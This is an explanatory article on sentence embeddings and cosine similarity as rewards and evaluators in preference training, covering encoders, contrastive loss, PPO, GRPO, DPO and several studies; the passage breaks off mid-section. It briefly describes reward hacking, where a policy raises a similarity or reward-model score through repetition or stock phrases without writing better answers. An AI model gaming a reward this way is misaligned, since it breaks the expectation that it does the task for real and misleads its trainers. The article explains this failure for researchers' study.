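# Sentence embeddings as rewards and evaluators in preference and alignment training

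## Embeddings, cosine similarity and the steps of preference training

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an encoder computes it, and texts with related meanings should get similar lists. Comparing two lists to measure how alike the texts are takes almost no computing time. People usually use this measure for search and clustering, but those who train language models also use it to reward a model for writing answers close to a good one, decide which of two answers counts as better, select training data and grade the finished model. In each case, they assume that closeness between embeddings tracks what they want from an answer.

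### From text to vector

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens, so that "bank" next to "river" gets a different vector from "bank" next to "loan". The text still has one vector per token, and pooling reduces these to a single vector of fixed size. *DefSent* (2021), a paper on training encoders with dictionary definitions, describes three pooling methods: take the mean of the token vectors, take the largest value at each position in the vectors, or keep only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. With two tokens at (2, 6) and (4, 2), mean pooling gives (3, 4).

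Cosine similarity compares two pooled vectors by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors position by position and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1. Length does not affect the similarity, so (6, 8), which is (3, 4) doubled, also has a similarity of 0.96 to (4, 3).

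Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the similarity scores between them tend to fill only part of the possible range. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, an open-source library for running and training these models, gives an example using embeddinggemma-2, a recent Google encoder that turns a text or a picture into 768 numbers. The caption "A green car parked in front of a yellow building" scores 0.75 against a picture of a car and 0.58 against a picture of a bee. The ranking is correct, but the score for the bee is still far above zero, so a single similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated items score under the same encoder.

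### What Sentence-BERT changed

Many sentence encoders descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it largely to fill in missing words, and without further training, the cosine similarity between its vectors is a poor measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested this on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity and scored how well this ranking agreed with the human one, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, and the vector of BERT's start marker scored 29.19. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, scored 61.32.

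Researchers have offered different explanations for why BERT's sentence embeddings rank similarity badly. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) observes that BERT's word vectors occupy a narrow cone, so any two point in much the same direction. Within the cone, frequent words are close together and rare words are scattered, so a sentence's position depends partly on how common its words are. The cone alone would not explain the bad rankings, because raising every similarity score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. *PromptBERT* (2022) puts more weight on token frequency and other biases unrelated to meaning, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ditto*, found a bias towards uninformative words.

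Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT further on about one million labelled sentence pairs from two public datasets. They ran two copies of the network with identical weights, one on each sentence of a pair, and pooled the outputs into two vectors, u and v. A small classifier took u, v and their position-by-position difference |u − v| and predicted whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Because the classifier's input came only from the two vectors, training could reduce its errors only by getting the relevant information into them. One pass over the data raised the average score from 54.81 to 74.89. Many later encoders use contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matched texts closer together and those of unmatched texts further apart.

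### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

Sentence-BERT is a bi-encoder, which embeds each text separately and then compares the vectors. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and outputs one score. BERT already worked as a cross-encoder on sentence pairs, but Reimers and Gurevych objected to the amount of computation this required. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences means running a cross-encoder on 49,995,000 pairs, which takes about 65 hours on a single V100 graphics processor. A bi-encoder computes the 10,000 embeddings in about 5 seconds, and the cosine comparisons add about 0.01 seconds.

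That time saving comes from reusing each embedding, so it shrinks when a text is compared only once. Computing a reward in training often involves just one comparison, because each new answer has a single reference answer. The Sentence Transformers documentation describes scoring a fixed set of pairs as the typical use of a cross-encoder. The figure of 65 hours against 5 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how long a cross-encoder would take to compute rewards.

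The two designs also differ in the information they can use. In a cross-encoder, attention (the mechanism that passes information between tokens) runs across both texts at once, so the network can compare them word by word. A bi-encoder has to compress each text without any information about the other. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as fully similar only if they made the same claim for the same reasons. When the training data covered all three topics, the cross-encoder scored 74.84 and the bi-encoder 74.13. When the training data covered two topics and the test used the third, the scores fell to 57.23 and 50.65, with the bi-encoder losing about six points more. A language model in training can easily write answers on topics that the encoder's training never covered.

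### The steps of preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model to give answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of the many rounds of training that leading models now go through. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models.

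OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate hired labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, the labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives several preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the preference data is noisy.

A reward model learns from these pairs to give any answer a single number. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one value. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

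P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all pairs, with y⁺ as the chosen answer. If both answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

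In the third step the language model, which the literature now calls the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the policy's answers, includes a cost for drifting from the starting model:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The probability of answer y is π(y|x) under the policy and π₀(y|x) under the model from the first step. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a larger β penalizes drift more heavily. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the answers varied. Without it, the policy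 is freer to raise the reward without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models, which can check a final answer directly, omit the penalty. A similarity score, like a reward model, is a proxy for quality, so both reasons for the penalty still apply when the score is used as the reward.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the third step. PPO needs an advantage A for each token, which measures how much better things turned out than expected, and a second network called the value model supplies the expectation. The algorithm then takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and maximises

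min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Once an update has made the token more than 1.2 times as probable as before, the expression stops growing and PPO pushes no further on that token. With a negative advantage the same thing happens below 0.8.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and did away with the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and so takes a lot of memory. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and the group's average reward takes the place of the expectation. The advantage of answer i is

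Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and every token of the answer gets this value. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages depend on the relative spacing of the similarity scores, not on how widely they are spread. For example, four answers whose cosine similarities to a reference are 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82 have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of about 0.045, so their advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Similarities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would give the same advantages. GRPO can therefore still use an encoder whose scores fall in a narrow band, but differences too small to be meaningful also produce full-sized updates. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

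Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. It starts from a known result: the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the extra term cancels and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

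−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Lowering the standard DPO loss makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The loss takes into account only which answer was chosen, so if similarity scores determine the choice, a difference of 0.01 and a difference of 0.40 produce the same label.

### Where a similarity score can enter

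A similarity score can enter this process as a reward, a preference label, a data filter or an evaluation. As a reward, it replaces the reward model in the third step. An encoder embeds the policy's answer and a reference answer, and PPO or GRPO uses their cosine similarity as r. This method doesn't require preference pairs, but every prompt needs a reference answer. As a preference label, the score replaces the labeler's judgment, and the answer closer to some target is labeled as chosen. The resulting pairs can be used to train a reward model or to train the policy directly with DPO.

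A data filter selects which examples to train on without changing the human labels. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, embedded the chosen answer, the rejected answer and the policy's own answer to the same prompt. They kept pairs that were highly similar to the policy's answer, so that the reward model would learn from the kind of text it had to judge. Their filter picked 2,000 records at a time from about 75,000.

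For evaluation, researchers compare a trained model's outputs with references and report the average score. An inaccurate score misleads readers but doesn't change the model. When the same score is used as a reward, its error affects the model at every update, and the policy keeps producing new answers that might get higher rewards because of the error.

Some rewards and evaluations use a related measure, BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019). It matches each token in one text to the token in the other text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity, then averages these similarities. Averaging over the output's tokens gives precision, averaging over the reference's tokens gives recall, and the usual final score, F1, combines the two. BERTScore never forms a vector for the whole sentence. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang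 and colleagues, 2025) tried BERTScore as a GRPO reward for long answers, alongside PrefBERT, a small model introduced in the paper. PrefBERT takes the reference and the answer together as input, as a cross-encoder does.

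## How fine-tuning decides what an encoder treats as similar

Two texts can be alike in topic, meaning, tone or author. Which of these likenesses raises their cosine similarity depends on the pairs of texts on which developers fine-tuned the encoder, not on the formula. Fine-tuning on paraphrases places texts with the same meaning close together, while fine-tuning on questions and answers places a question close to its answer, although the two mean different things. Anyone who uses cosine similarity as a reward therefore rewards the kind of match that the encoder's developers chose for the training pairs.

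### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training needs an anchor text, a positive that should be close to it and some negatives that should be further away. The usual loss for one anchor is

L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, sⱼ is the similarity between the anchor and negative j, and τ is a small positive number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from all the candidates, if higher similarity makes a candidate more likely.

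Suppose the anchor is "The bank raised its interest rate" and the positive is "The bank put its rates up". The two negatives are "The bank cut its interest rate" and "Otters sleep on their backs". The encoder gives the positive a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, and gives the negatives 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. With τ = 0.1, the exponentials are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁶ ≈ 403 and e² ≈ 7. The fraction is 2,981/3,392 ≈ 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13.

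Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the denominator. The sentence about the rate cut has a share of about 12% and the sentence about otters 0.2%, so training pushes the first away roughly 55 times as hard. At τ = 1, it would push only 1.5 times as hard. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the positive.

Most negatives come from the training batch, where each anchor can use the positives of all the other pairs as its negatives. These in-batch negatives need no labels or extra encoding, but some of them may be good matches for the anchor. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google leaves out exact duplicates for this reason. Google also uses the other anchors as negatives, because queries and passages could otherwise end up in separate regions of the embedding space.

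In-batch negatives are usually about a different topic from the anchor, so an encoder can get a low loss just by matching topics. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which resemble the anchor but are not matches. A common way to find them is to rank a large collection of texts by similarity to the anchor, using an existing encoder, and take the top results other than the known positive. Developers often discard any result that scores too close to the positive, since it may be a correct match that nobody labelled.

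### What different pairs teach

The table shows what could count as a match for the sentence "The clinic shut early on Friday" under different kinds of training data.

| Kind of pair | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "On Friday the clinic closed ahead of time" | A random sentence |
| Entailment | "The clinic closed on Friday" | "The clinic stayed open late on Friday" |
| Translation | "La clinique a fermé tôt vendredi" | A French sentence about something else |
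| Search | "When did the clinic close on Friday?" | A question that the sentence doesn't answer |
| Same author | The writer's comment on a football match | Someone else's comment on the clinic |

Training on paraphrases teaches an encoder to ignore differences in wording. But if the negatives are chosen at random, training does little to separate sentences that make different claims about the same subject, such as a particular clinic.

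Entailment data can train an encoder to separate sentences that share a topic but differ in meaning. The datasets that Reimers and Gurevych used for Sentence-BERT label implication and contradiction, so developers can take an anchor sentence and use a sentence it implies as the positive and one that contradicts it as the hard negative. The contradiction often shares the anchor's topic and many of its words, so the encoder can't rely on those to tell the positive from the negative. Some researchers go further and train encoders specifically on negation and hedging.

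Entailment also has a drawback, because it can hold in only one direction while cosine similarity is symmetric. "The clinic shut early on Friday" implies "The clinic closed on Friday", but not the reverse. Training on such a pair pulls the two sentences' embeddings together even though the second omits that the clinic closed early. An encoder trained on many such pairs may give a vague answer a high similarity to a precise reference.

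Training on translation pairs teaches an encoder to ignore a text's language. Google built LaBSE, a widely used multilingual encoder, largely from such pairs. In *Top 10 Multilingual Embedding Models for RAG*, Sarı compared ten encoders on finding the right review among about 606,000 Amazon reviews in six languages. LaBSE came second to last, and a search encoder with less than a quarter of LaBSE's parameters beat much larger models. This was one test by an industry website, and the encoders differ in age and design as well as in training pairs. Still, the result fits the idea that matching translations and matching queries to documents are different skills.

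One encoder can also measure similarity in several ways. EmbeddingGemma 2 takes a short prefix that names the task, such as a search query, and the prefix changes the vector. Jina AI trained *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) with a different contrastive loss for each type of task. The same two texts can get different scores under different task settings, so a researcher who computes rewards with such an encoder also has to choose a setting.

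### Style against topic

Same-author pairs show how much the training data can change what an encoder treats as similar. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, wanted an encoder that placed texts with the same writing style close together, regardless of topic. They had no style labels, so they assumed that comments by the same Reddit user would usually share a style.

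One of their anchors is "don't suggest an open relationship if you're not ready". Another person in the same conversation wrote "Aren't open relationships about fixing something in the relationship?" A topic encoder should score this pair high, since both comments are about open relationships. A style encoder should score it low, because the first comment starts in lower case and has no final punctuation, while the second is a conventionally written question. The style encoder should place the anchor closer to "it's clear that these are wildly different situations", a comment by the anchor's author on a different topic.

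The problem is that people tend to return to the same subjects, so an encoder can often recognise an author by topic. Wegmann and colleagues trained on 210,000 anchor comments and took the negatives from random comments, the same Reddit community or the same conversation. They then measured how often the encoder placed the anchor closer to its author's other comment than to the negative. Guessing would give 50%.

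| Negatives in training | Random negatives in the test | Same-conversation negatives in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77% | 59% |
| Same conversation | 70% | 68% |

The encoder trained with random negatives did well only on tests where topic was a useful cue. Training with negatives from the same conversation removed most of this reliance on topic, and accuracy then varied little between tests.

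In a harder test, the encoder had to place an anchor closer to a sentence with the same style but different content than to a paraphrase in a different style. RoBERTa, the BERT-like model the researchers started from, did so 5% of the time. Style training raised this to 24% with random negatives and 42% with same-conversation negatives. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best style encoder favoured content more often than not. That encoder reached 69% for formal against informal writing but only 4% for the use of contractions. Wegmann and colleagues point out that the task is difficult because the paraphrase usually shares many words with the anchor.

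They also grouped comments by their embeddings to see what the best encoder had learned. In one group, 97% of comments had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the other groups. In another, 90% used curly apostrophes, compared with an average of 0% in the other groups. An encoder like this could help reward a consistent tone, but its score would be a poor measure of whether an answer was correct.

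### The leading encoders of 2026

Which encoder leads depends on the benchmark. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) averages results over many tasks, including classification, clustering, search and sentence similarity. Microsoft (2026) reported that its largest Harrier model ranked first on the multilingual version on April 6, 2026, with an average of 74.3 over 131 tasks. RTEB tests only retrieval, or finding relevant documents for a query. NVIDIA's Nemotron family led RTEB as of November 30, 2026, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026). NVIDIA reported an RTEB score of 78.5 for its 8-billion-parameter text encoder. This score can't be compared with Harrier's 74.3 because the tasks are different.

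Even the order within one leaderboard depends partly on method. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) points out that the tasks use different kinds of scores, so the ranking depends on how the benchmark's organisers combine them. Developers may also have trained their models on data from some of the tasks. The ranking table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* has a "zero-shot" column, which gives the share of tasks whose data was not used in training. It lists 78% for Harrier and 99% for NVIDIA's third-placed llama-embed-nemotron-8b, so training on task data may account for some of Harrier's lead.

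Microsoft trained Harrier with contrastive losses in two stages. The first used more than 2 billion weakly supervised pairs, which developers typically get from texts that already belong together, such as a title and its article. The second used more than 10 million higher-quality examples. GPT-5 generated some of the data, and other language models filtered out bad pairs.

*Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b led the multilingual MTEB leaderboard in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Llama‑Embed‑Nemotron‑8B Text Embedding Model Ranks First on Multilingual MTEB Leaderboard* (2025) describes a training set of 16 million pairs, half public and half synthetic, in which the positive is a passage that answers the query. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-embed-1b* lists more than 8.5 million samples from 161 dataset files for a newer 1-billion-parameter encoder. Language models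 now write and select a good part of this data, so they help determine what the encoder treats as a match.

Search training is poorly suited to rewards because a reward usually compares an answer with a reference answer, while a search pair matches a question with a passage. Two good answers to the same question move towards each other only because both move towards the question. Google also uses other passages as negatives, which pushes passages apart. Its training mixture does include sentence-similarity data, which compares sentences with each other, but a high place on a retrieval leaderboard is still weak evidence that an encoder compares two answers well.

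### How rescaling can change the cosine

In some models, the training data and the loss together don't determine the cosine similarities. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a type of linear model used in recommender systems. Such a model gives each user and each item a vector, and uses the dot product of the two to predict whether the user will choose the item.

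The data is a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. One common training objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a regularization penalty that discourages large values. A and B appear in the loss only as the product ABᵀ. If we multiply one column of A by 3 and divide the matching column of B by 3, the product and the loss don't change, so the loss doesn't determine how the columns are scaled.

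Here is a case with two dimensions, one user and two items. Each row is a rescaled version of the same model.

| Change to the items' first dimension | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | User · item 1 | User · item 2 | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiply by 3 | (2, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 9 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Divide by 3 | (18, 3) | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | 9 | 3 | −0.8 |

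All three versions make the same predictions for the user because the dot products between users and items stay fixed. But judged by their cosine, the two items look unrelated in the first version, alike in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Their dot product also changes, from 0 in the first version to 8 in the second and about −0.9 in the third.

Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, different scalings of the same trained model led to very different groupings of the items.

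Whether the cosines are unique depends on the training objective. Another common objective uses the penalty λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately. Rescaling then changes the loss, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

Steck and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to an encoder whose loss is computed from cosines. Stretching one dimension of its embeddings would generally change the cosines and therefore the loss, so training constrains the scaling. They recommend training on cosine similarity as a remedy. Many current encoders, including Harrier (according to Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1*) and Nemotron 3 Embed (according to NVIDIA), also scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

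The warning applies better to the original Sentence-BERT. Its training loss came from a classifier rather than from cosines, so stretching a dimension could change the cosines without changing any prediction, because the classifier's weights could compensate. The cosines still agreed fairly well with human ratings, so this freedom does not necessarily do much harm in practice. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, but they analysed only linear ones.

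### Frequent words in BERT

Before contrastive encoders became common, researchers often took cosines directly from BERT's word vectors. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that these cosines understate the similarity of frequent words.

Their first test used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". The researchers used a cosine cutoff of 0.8, which best separated the two labels. Among the 10% of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% had cosines that passed the cutoff.

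The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences. They controlled for senses because frequent words tend to have more of them, which could have explained the gap. The effect also appeared in a second dataset, which included pairs of different words that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10.

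They suspect that the cause is geometric. For each of 39,621 words, they took its vectors from ten sentences and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing them. More frequent words tended to have larger spheres, with a correlation of 0.62 between the radius and the logarithm of the frequency. If a word's vectors are more spread out, two of them can be further apart in angle even when the meaning is the same. Correcting for frequency by adding it to a linear model that predicted human ratings barely helped, raising the share of variation the model explained from 44.3% to 44.6%.

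This matters for BERTScore, which matches individual token vectors by cosine similarity. But the figures are for BERT without further training. Contrastive training on whole texts rearranges the vectors, so the gap between 54% and 25% is weak evidence of how large any such effect is in Harrier or Nemotron.

### Why a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

For BERT's word vectors, a cosine of 0.8 was the borderline between the same meaning and different meanings, but the matching caption and picture in the earlier embeddinggemma-2 example scored only 0.75. One reason for such differences is that the contrastive loss depends only on the gaps between the scores. If the positive scores 0.8 and the negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, adding 0.1 to all three doesn't change the loss.

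The temperature also affects the scale. If τ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 give the same loss as before, because the gaps need to be only half as wide. The sentence about otters would score 0.2 under one encoder and 0.5 under the other, even though both have the same loss on the training example.

Google tries to make EmbeddingGemma 2's similarity scores easier to interpret. Schechter Vera and colleagues explain that the training loss includes small penalties on the similarities of positives and hard negatives, to make the absolute values more useful for tasks with a cutoff. Another term penalises the squared dot product between the embeddings of unrelated texts, which moves them towards right angles and a score of 0. An encoder trained without such terms can rank texts just as well with scores in a different range.

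Encoders also differ in how far a given edit moves the similarity score. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either an article or the word "not" into sentences and compared each result with the original. On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the score distributions for the two edits overlapped by 2% for a Dutch encoder and by 20% for LaBSE. The exact figures may be unreliable, because elsewhere in their results one encoder often gave scores near −1 after a single word was added, which may point to a fault in the set-up.

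A researcher can find out what a similarity score of 0.8 means for a particular encoder by scoring known matches and unrelated pairs from the same kind of text. If only the order of the scores matters, no cutoff is needed. Wegmann and colleagues avoided one when evaluating their style encoders because cosine similarity had no natural threshold for deciding that two comments had the same author. A cutoff chosen for one encoder needs rechecking for another, since a filter that keeps everything above 0.8 could keep nearly all the data with one encoder and almost none with another.

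## Rewarding an answer for its similarity to a reference

The most direct way to use an encoder in training is to reward the policy when the embedding of its answer is close to that of a known good answer. The good answer can come from a human expert or a stronger language model. Either way, the policy can only learn the qualities of the reference that the encoder can detect.

### The training loop

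A training step with a similarity reward has four parts:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt.
2. The encoder computes an embedding for each answer and for the reference.
3. A short formula turns the cosine similarity between the answer and the reference into a reward.
4. PPO or GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the policy, while the encoder stays the same.

The encoder scores only finished answers, so the reward doesn't indicate which words raised or lowered the score. Training has to infer this by sampling many answers and comparing their rewards.

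Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question, and their similarities to the reference are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. GRPO makes the answer that scored 0.9 more probable and the two that scored 0.6 less probable.

Now suppose the reward is 1 for the exact wording of the reference and 0 for anything else. All four answers would probably get 0. Each reward would then equal the group's mean, so every advantage would be zero, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains. The policy would learn nothing from this group, even though one answer was nearly right.

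### The case for partial credit

Translation researchers were making this argument years before GRPO. They often trained systems to raise BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) objected in *Beyond BLEU* that BLEU penalises synonyms and often gives quite different translations the same score, making it a poor guide to which is better. They replaced it with the cosine similarity from a small encoder they had trained on 16.77 million paraphrase pairs.

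The system produced eight candidate English translations for each German sentence. Two candidates for the same sentence had different similarity scores 99.0% of the time, but different BLEU scores only 85.1% of the time. For all four source languages, training on similarity raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did.

Human ratings were less clear. Translators rated how well 200 sentences per language conveyed the reference's information, on a scale from 0 to 5. For Czech, German and Russian, the system trained on similarity scored 0.10 to 0.15 points higher than the one trained on BLEU. It was also significantly better than the system before either kind of training, but only for Russian. For Turkish, it scored 0.78 against the BLEU system's 1.03 and often repeated itself. All the averages were below 1.4, where a rating of 1 meant that a translation had the right topic but the wrong meaning.

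Repetition had already been a problem in early tests. With similarity as the only reward, nothing stopped the system from writing long translations that repeated words. Wieting and colleagues therefore multiplied the similarity by a penalty for any difference in length from the reference:

(e^(1 − longer length / shorter length))^0.25

A translation twice as long as the reference keeps about 78% of its score, as does one half as long.

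A similarity reward also takes little computation, because a small encoder processes each answer once, whereas a language model judge must read the answer and write a verdict. It also spares people from comparing the policy's answers, though they still have to write the references if no stronger model is available to do it.

### GPT-2 with references from GPT-4o-mini

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, used a language model to write all the references. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the "parent", answered each prompt once before training. GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, then learned through PPO to write similar answers. The reward was

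max(0, cos)⁴

Raising the similarity to the fourth power spreads out the high scores. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 become rewards of 0.66 and 0.41, while a similarity of 0.5 becomes only 0.06.

Plashchinsky trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, with 100,000 sampled answers per policy. He then repeated the training with a binary reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For most tasks, an answer counted as correct if it matched the parent's answer exactly after simple clean-up. The binary reward stayed at or near zero on every task, apart from brief spikes.

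| Task | Policy | Encoder | Similarity reward late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the mixture of two colours | GPT-2 Small | Numberbatch | Still rising after a sharp jump |
| Give the opposite of a word | GPT-2 Small | Numberbatch | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Name the category of a word | GPT-2 Small | Numberbatch | 0.35 to 0.5 |
| Copy a sentence exactly | GPT-2 Large | text-embedding-3-large | 0.6 to 0.8 |
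| Rewrite a happy sentence as a sad one | GPT-2 Large | text-embedding-3-large | About 0.4 |

Numberbatch is a set of word vectors, so only the last two tasks tested a sentence encoder.

The results show that PPO raised the similarity reward but made no progress on the binary one. They don't show how much better the policies became at the tasks, because the two curves measure different things. A policy that never gives a correct answer scores 0 on the binary reward but can still score 0.4 on the similarity reward. Comparing the policies would require scoring both with the same checker, but Plashchinsky reports no task accuracy for either. He released the code but did not keep the trained models, so anyone who wants to measure their accuracy has to repeat the training.

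The copying task shows why accuracy matters. A perfect copy earns 1, and the policy averaged between 0.6 and 0.8. If all the copies were about equally good, their similarity to the original was around 0.88 to 0.95. A sentence with one wrong word could easily have a similarity in that range, even though the task requires an exact copy. The average could also come from a mixture of perfect copies and bad ones.

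On the sentiment task, the mean reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, which implies an average similarity of at most 0.80. The policy's entropy, which measures how much its choice of words varies, fell almost to zero. Plashchinsky suggests that the policy quickly found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and kept using them. These might be good rewrites, or they might be stock phrases that are moderately similar to any sad sentence. We can't tell which from the reward curve. Plashchinsky also doesn't report how an unchanged copy of the happy sentence would have scored, which matters because it has the same topic and many of the same words as the parent's answer.

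The policy also can't systematically outperform the parent under this reward and will copy its errors and biases, as Plashchinsky acknowledges. In one example, the parent rewrites "I feel excited about today" as "I feel empty today". If the policy wrote "I'm dreading today", it would lose reward for differing from the parent, even though its rewrite is at least as good.

Plashchinsky did not try the obvious alternative of fine-tuning GPT-2 directly on the parent's answers, which were already available. His experiment therefore supports partial credit over an all-or-nothing reward when correct answers are very rare, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was worth using.

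*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison of similarity and exact matching, though in a different kind of training. The researchers had language models continue a long text by a few tokens and rewarded them for staying close to the real continuation. One reward was the cosine similarity between the model's own internal vectors for its continuation and the real one, and the other was the share of tokens that matched exactly. On the same 12 long-text tasks, one model averaged 16.9 with the similarity reward and 16.6 with exact matching, and the other averaged 17.0 and 16.5.

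These gaps are much smaller than one might expect from Plashchinsky's curves. This may be partly because the exact-match reward also gave partial credit (a continuation with three of five tokens right earned 0.6). Hwang and colleagues did not use a sentence encoder either, so their result is only indirect evidence about sentence encoders.

### Explanations for an Italian medical exam

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, compared a similarity reward with other rewards on longer answers. They wanted a model that could explain questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exams, and used human tutors' step-by-step explanations as references. They started with an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, trained it on 28 textbooks, fine-tuned it on questions with explanations, and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per prompt.

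The encoder was an existing Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters. Most explanations had high similarities to one another, so Pappone and colleagues subtracted the answer's similarity to an average explanation:

R = 4 × [cos(answer, reference) − cos(answer, average explanation)]

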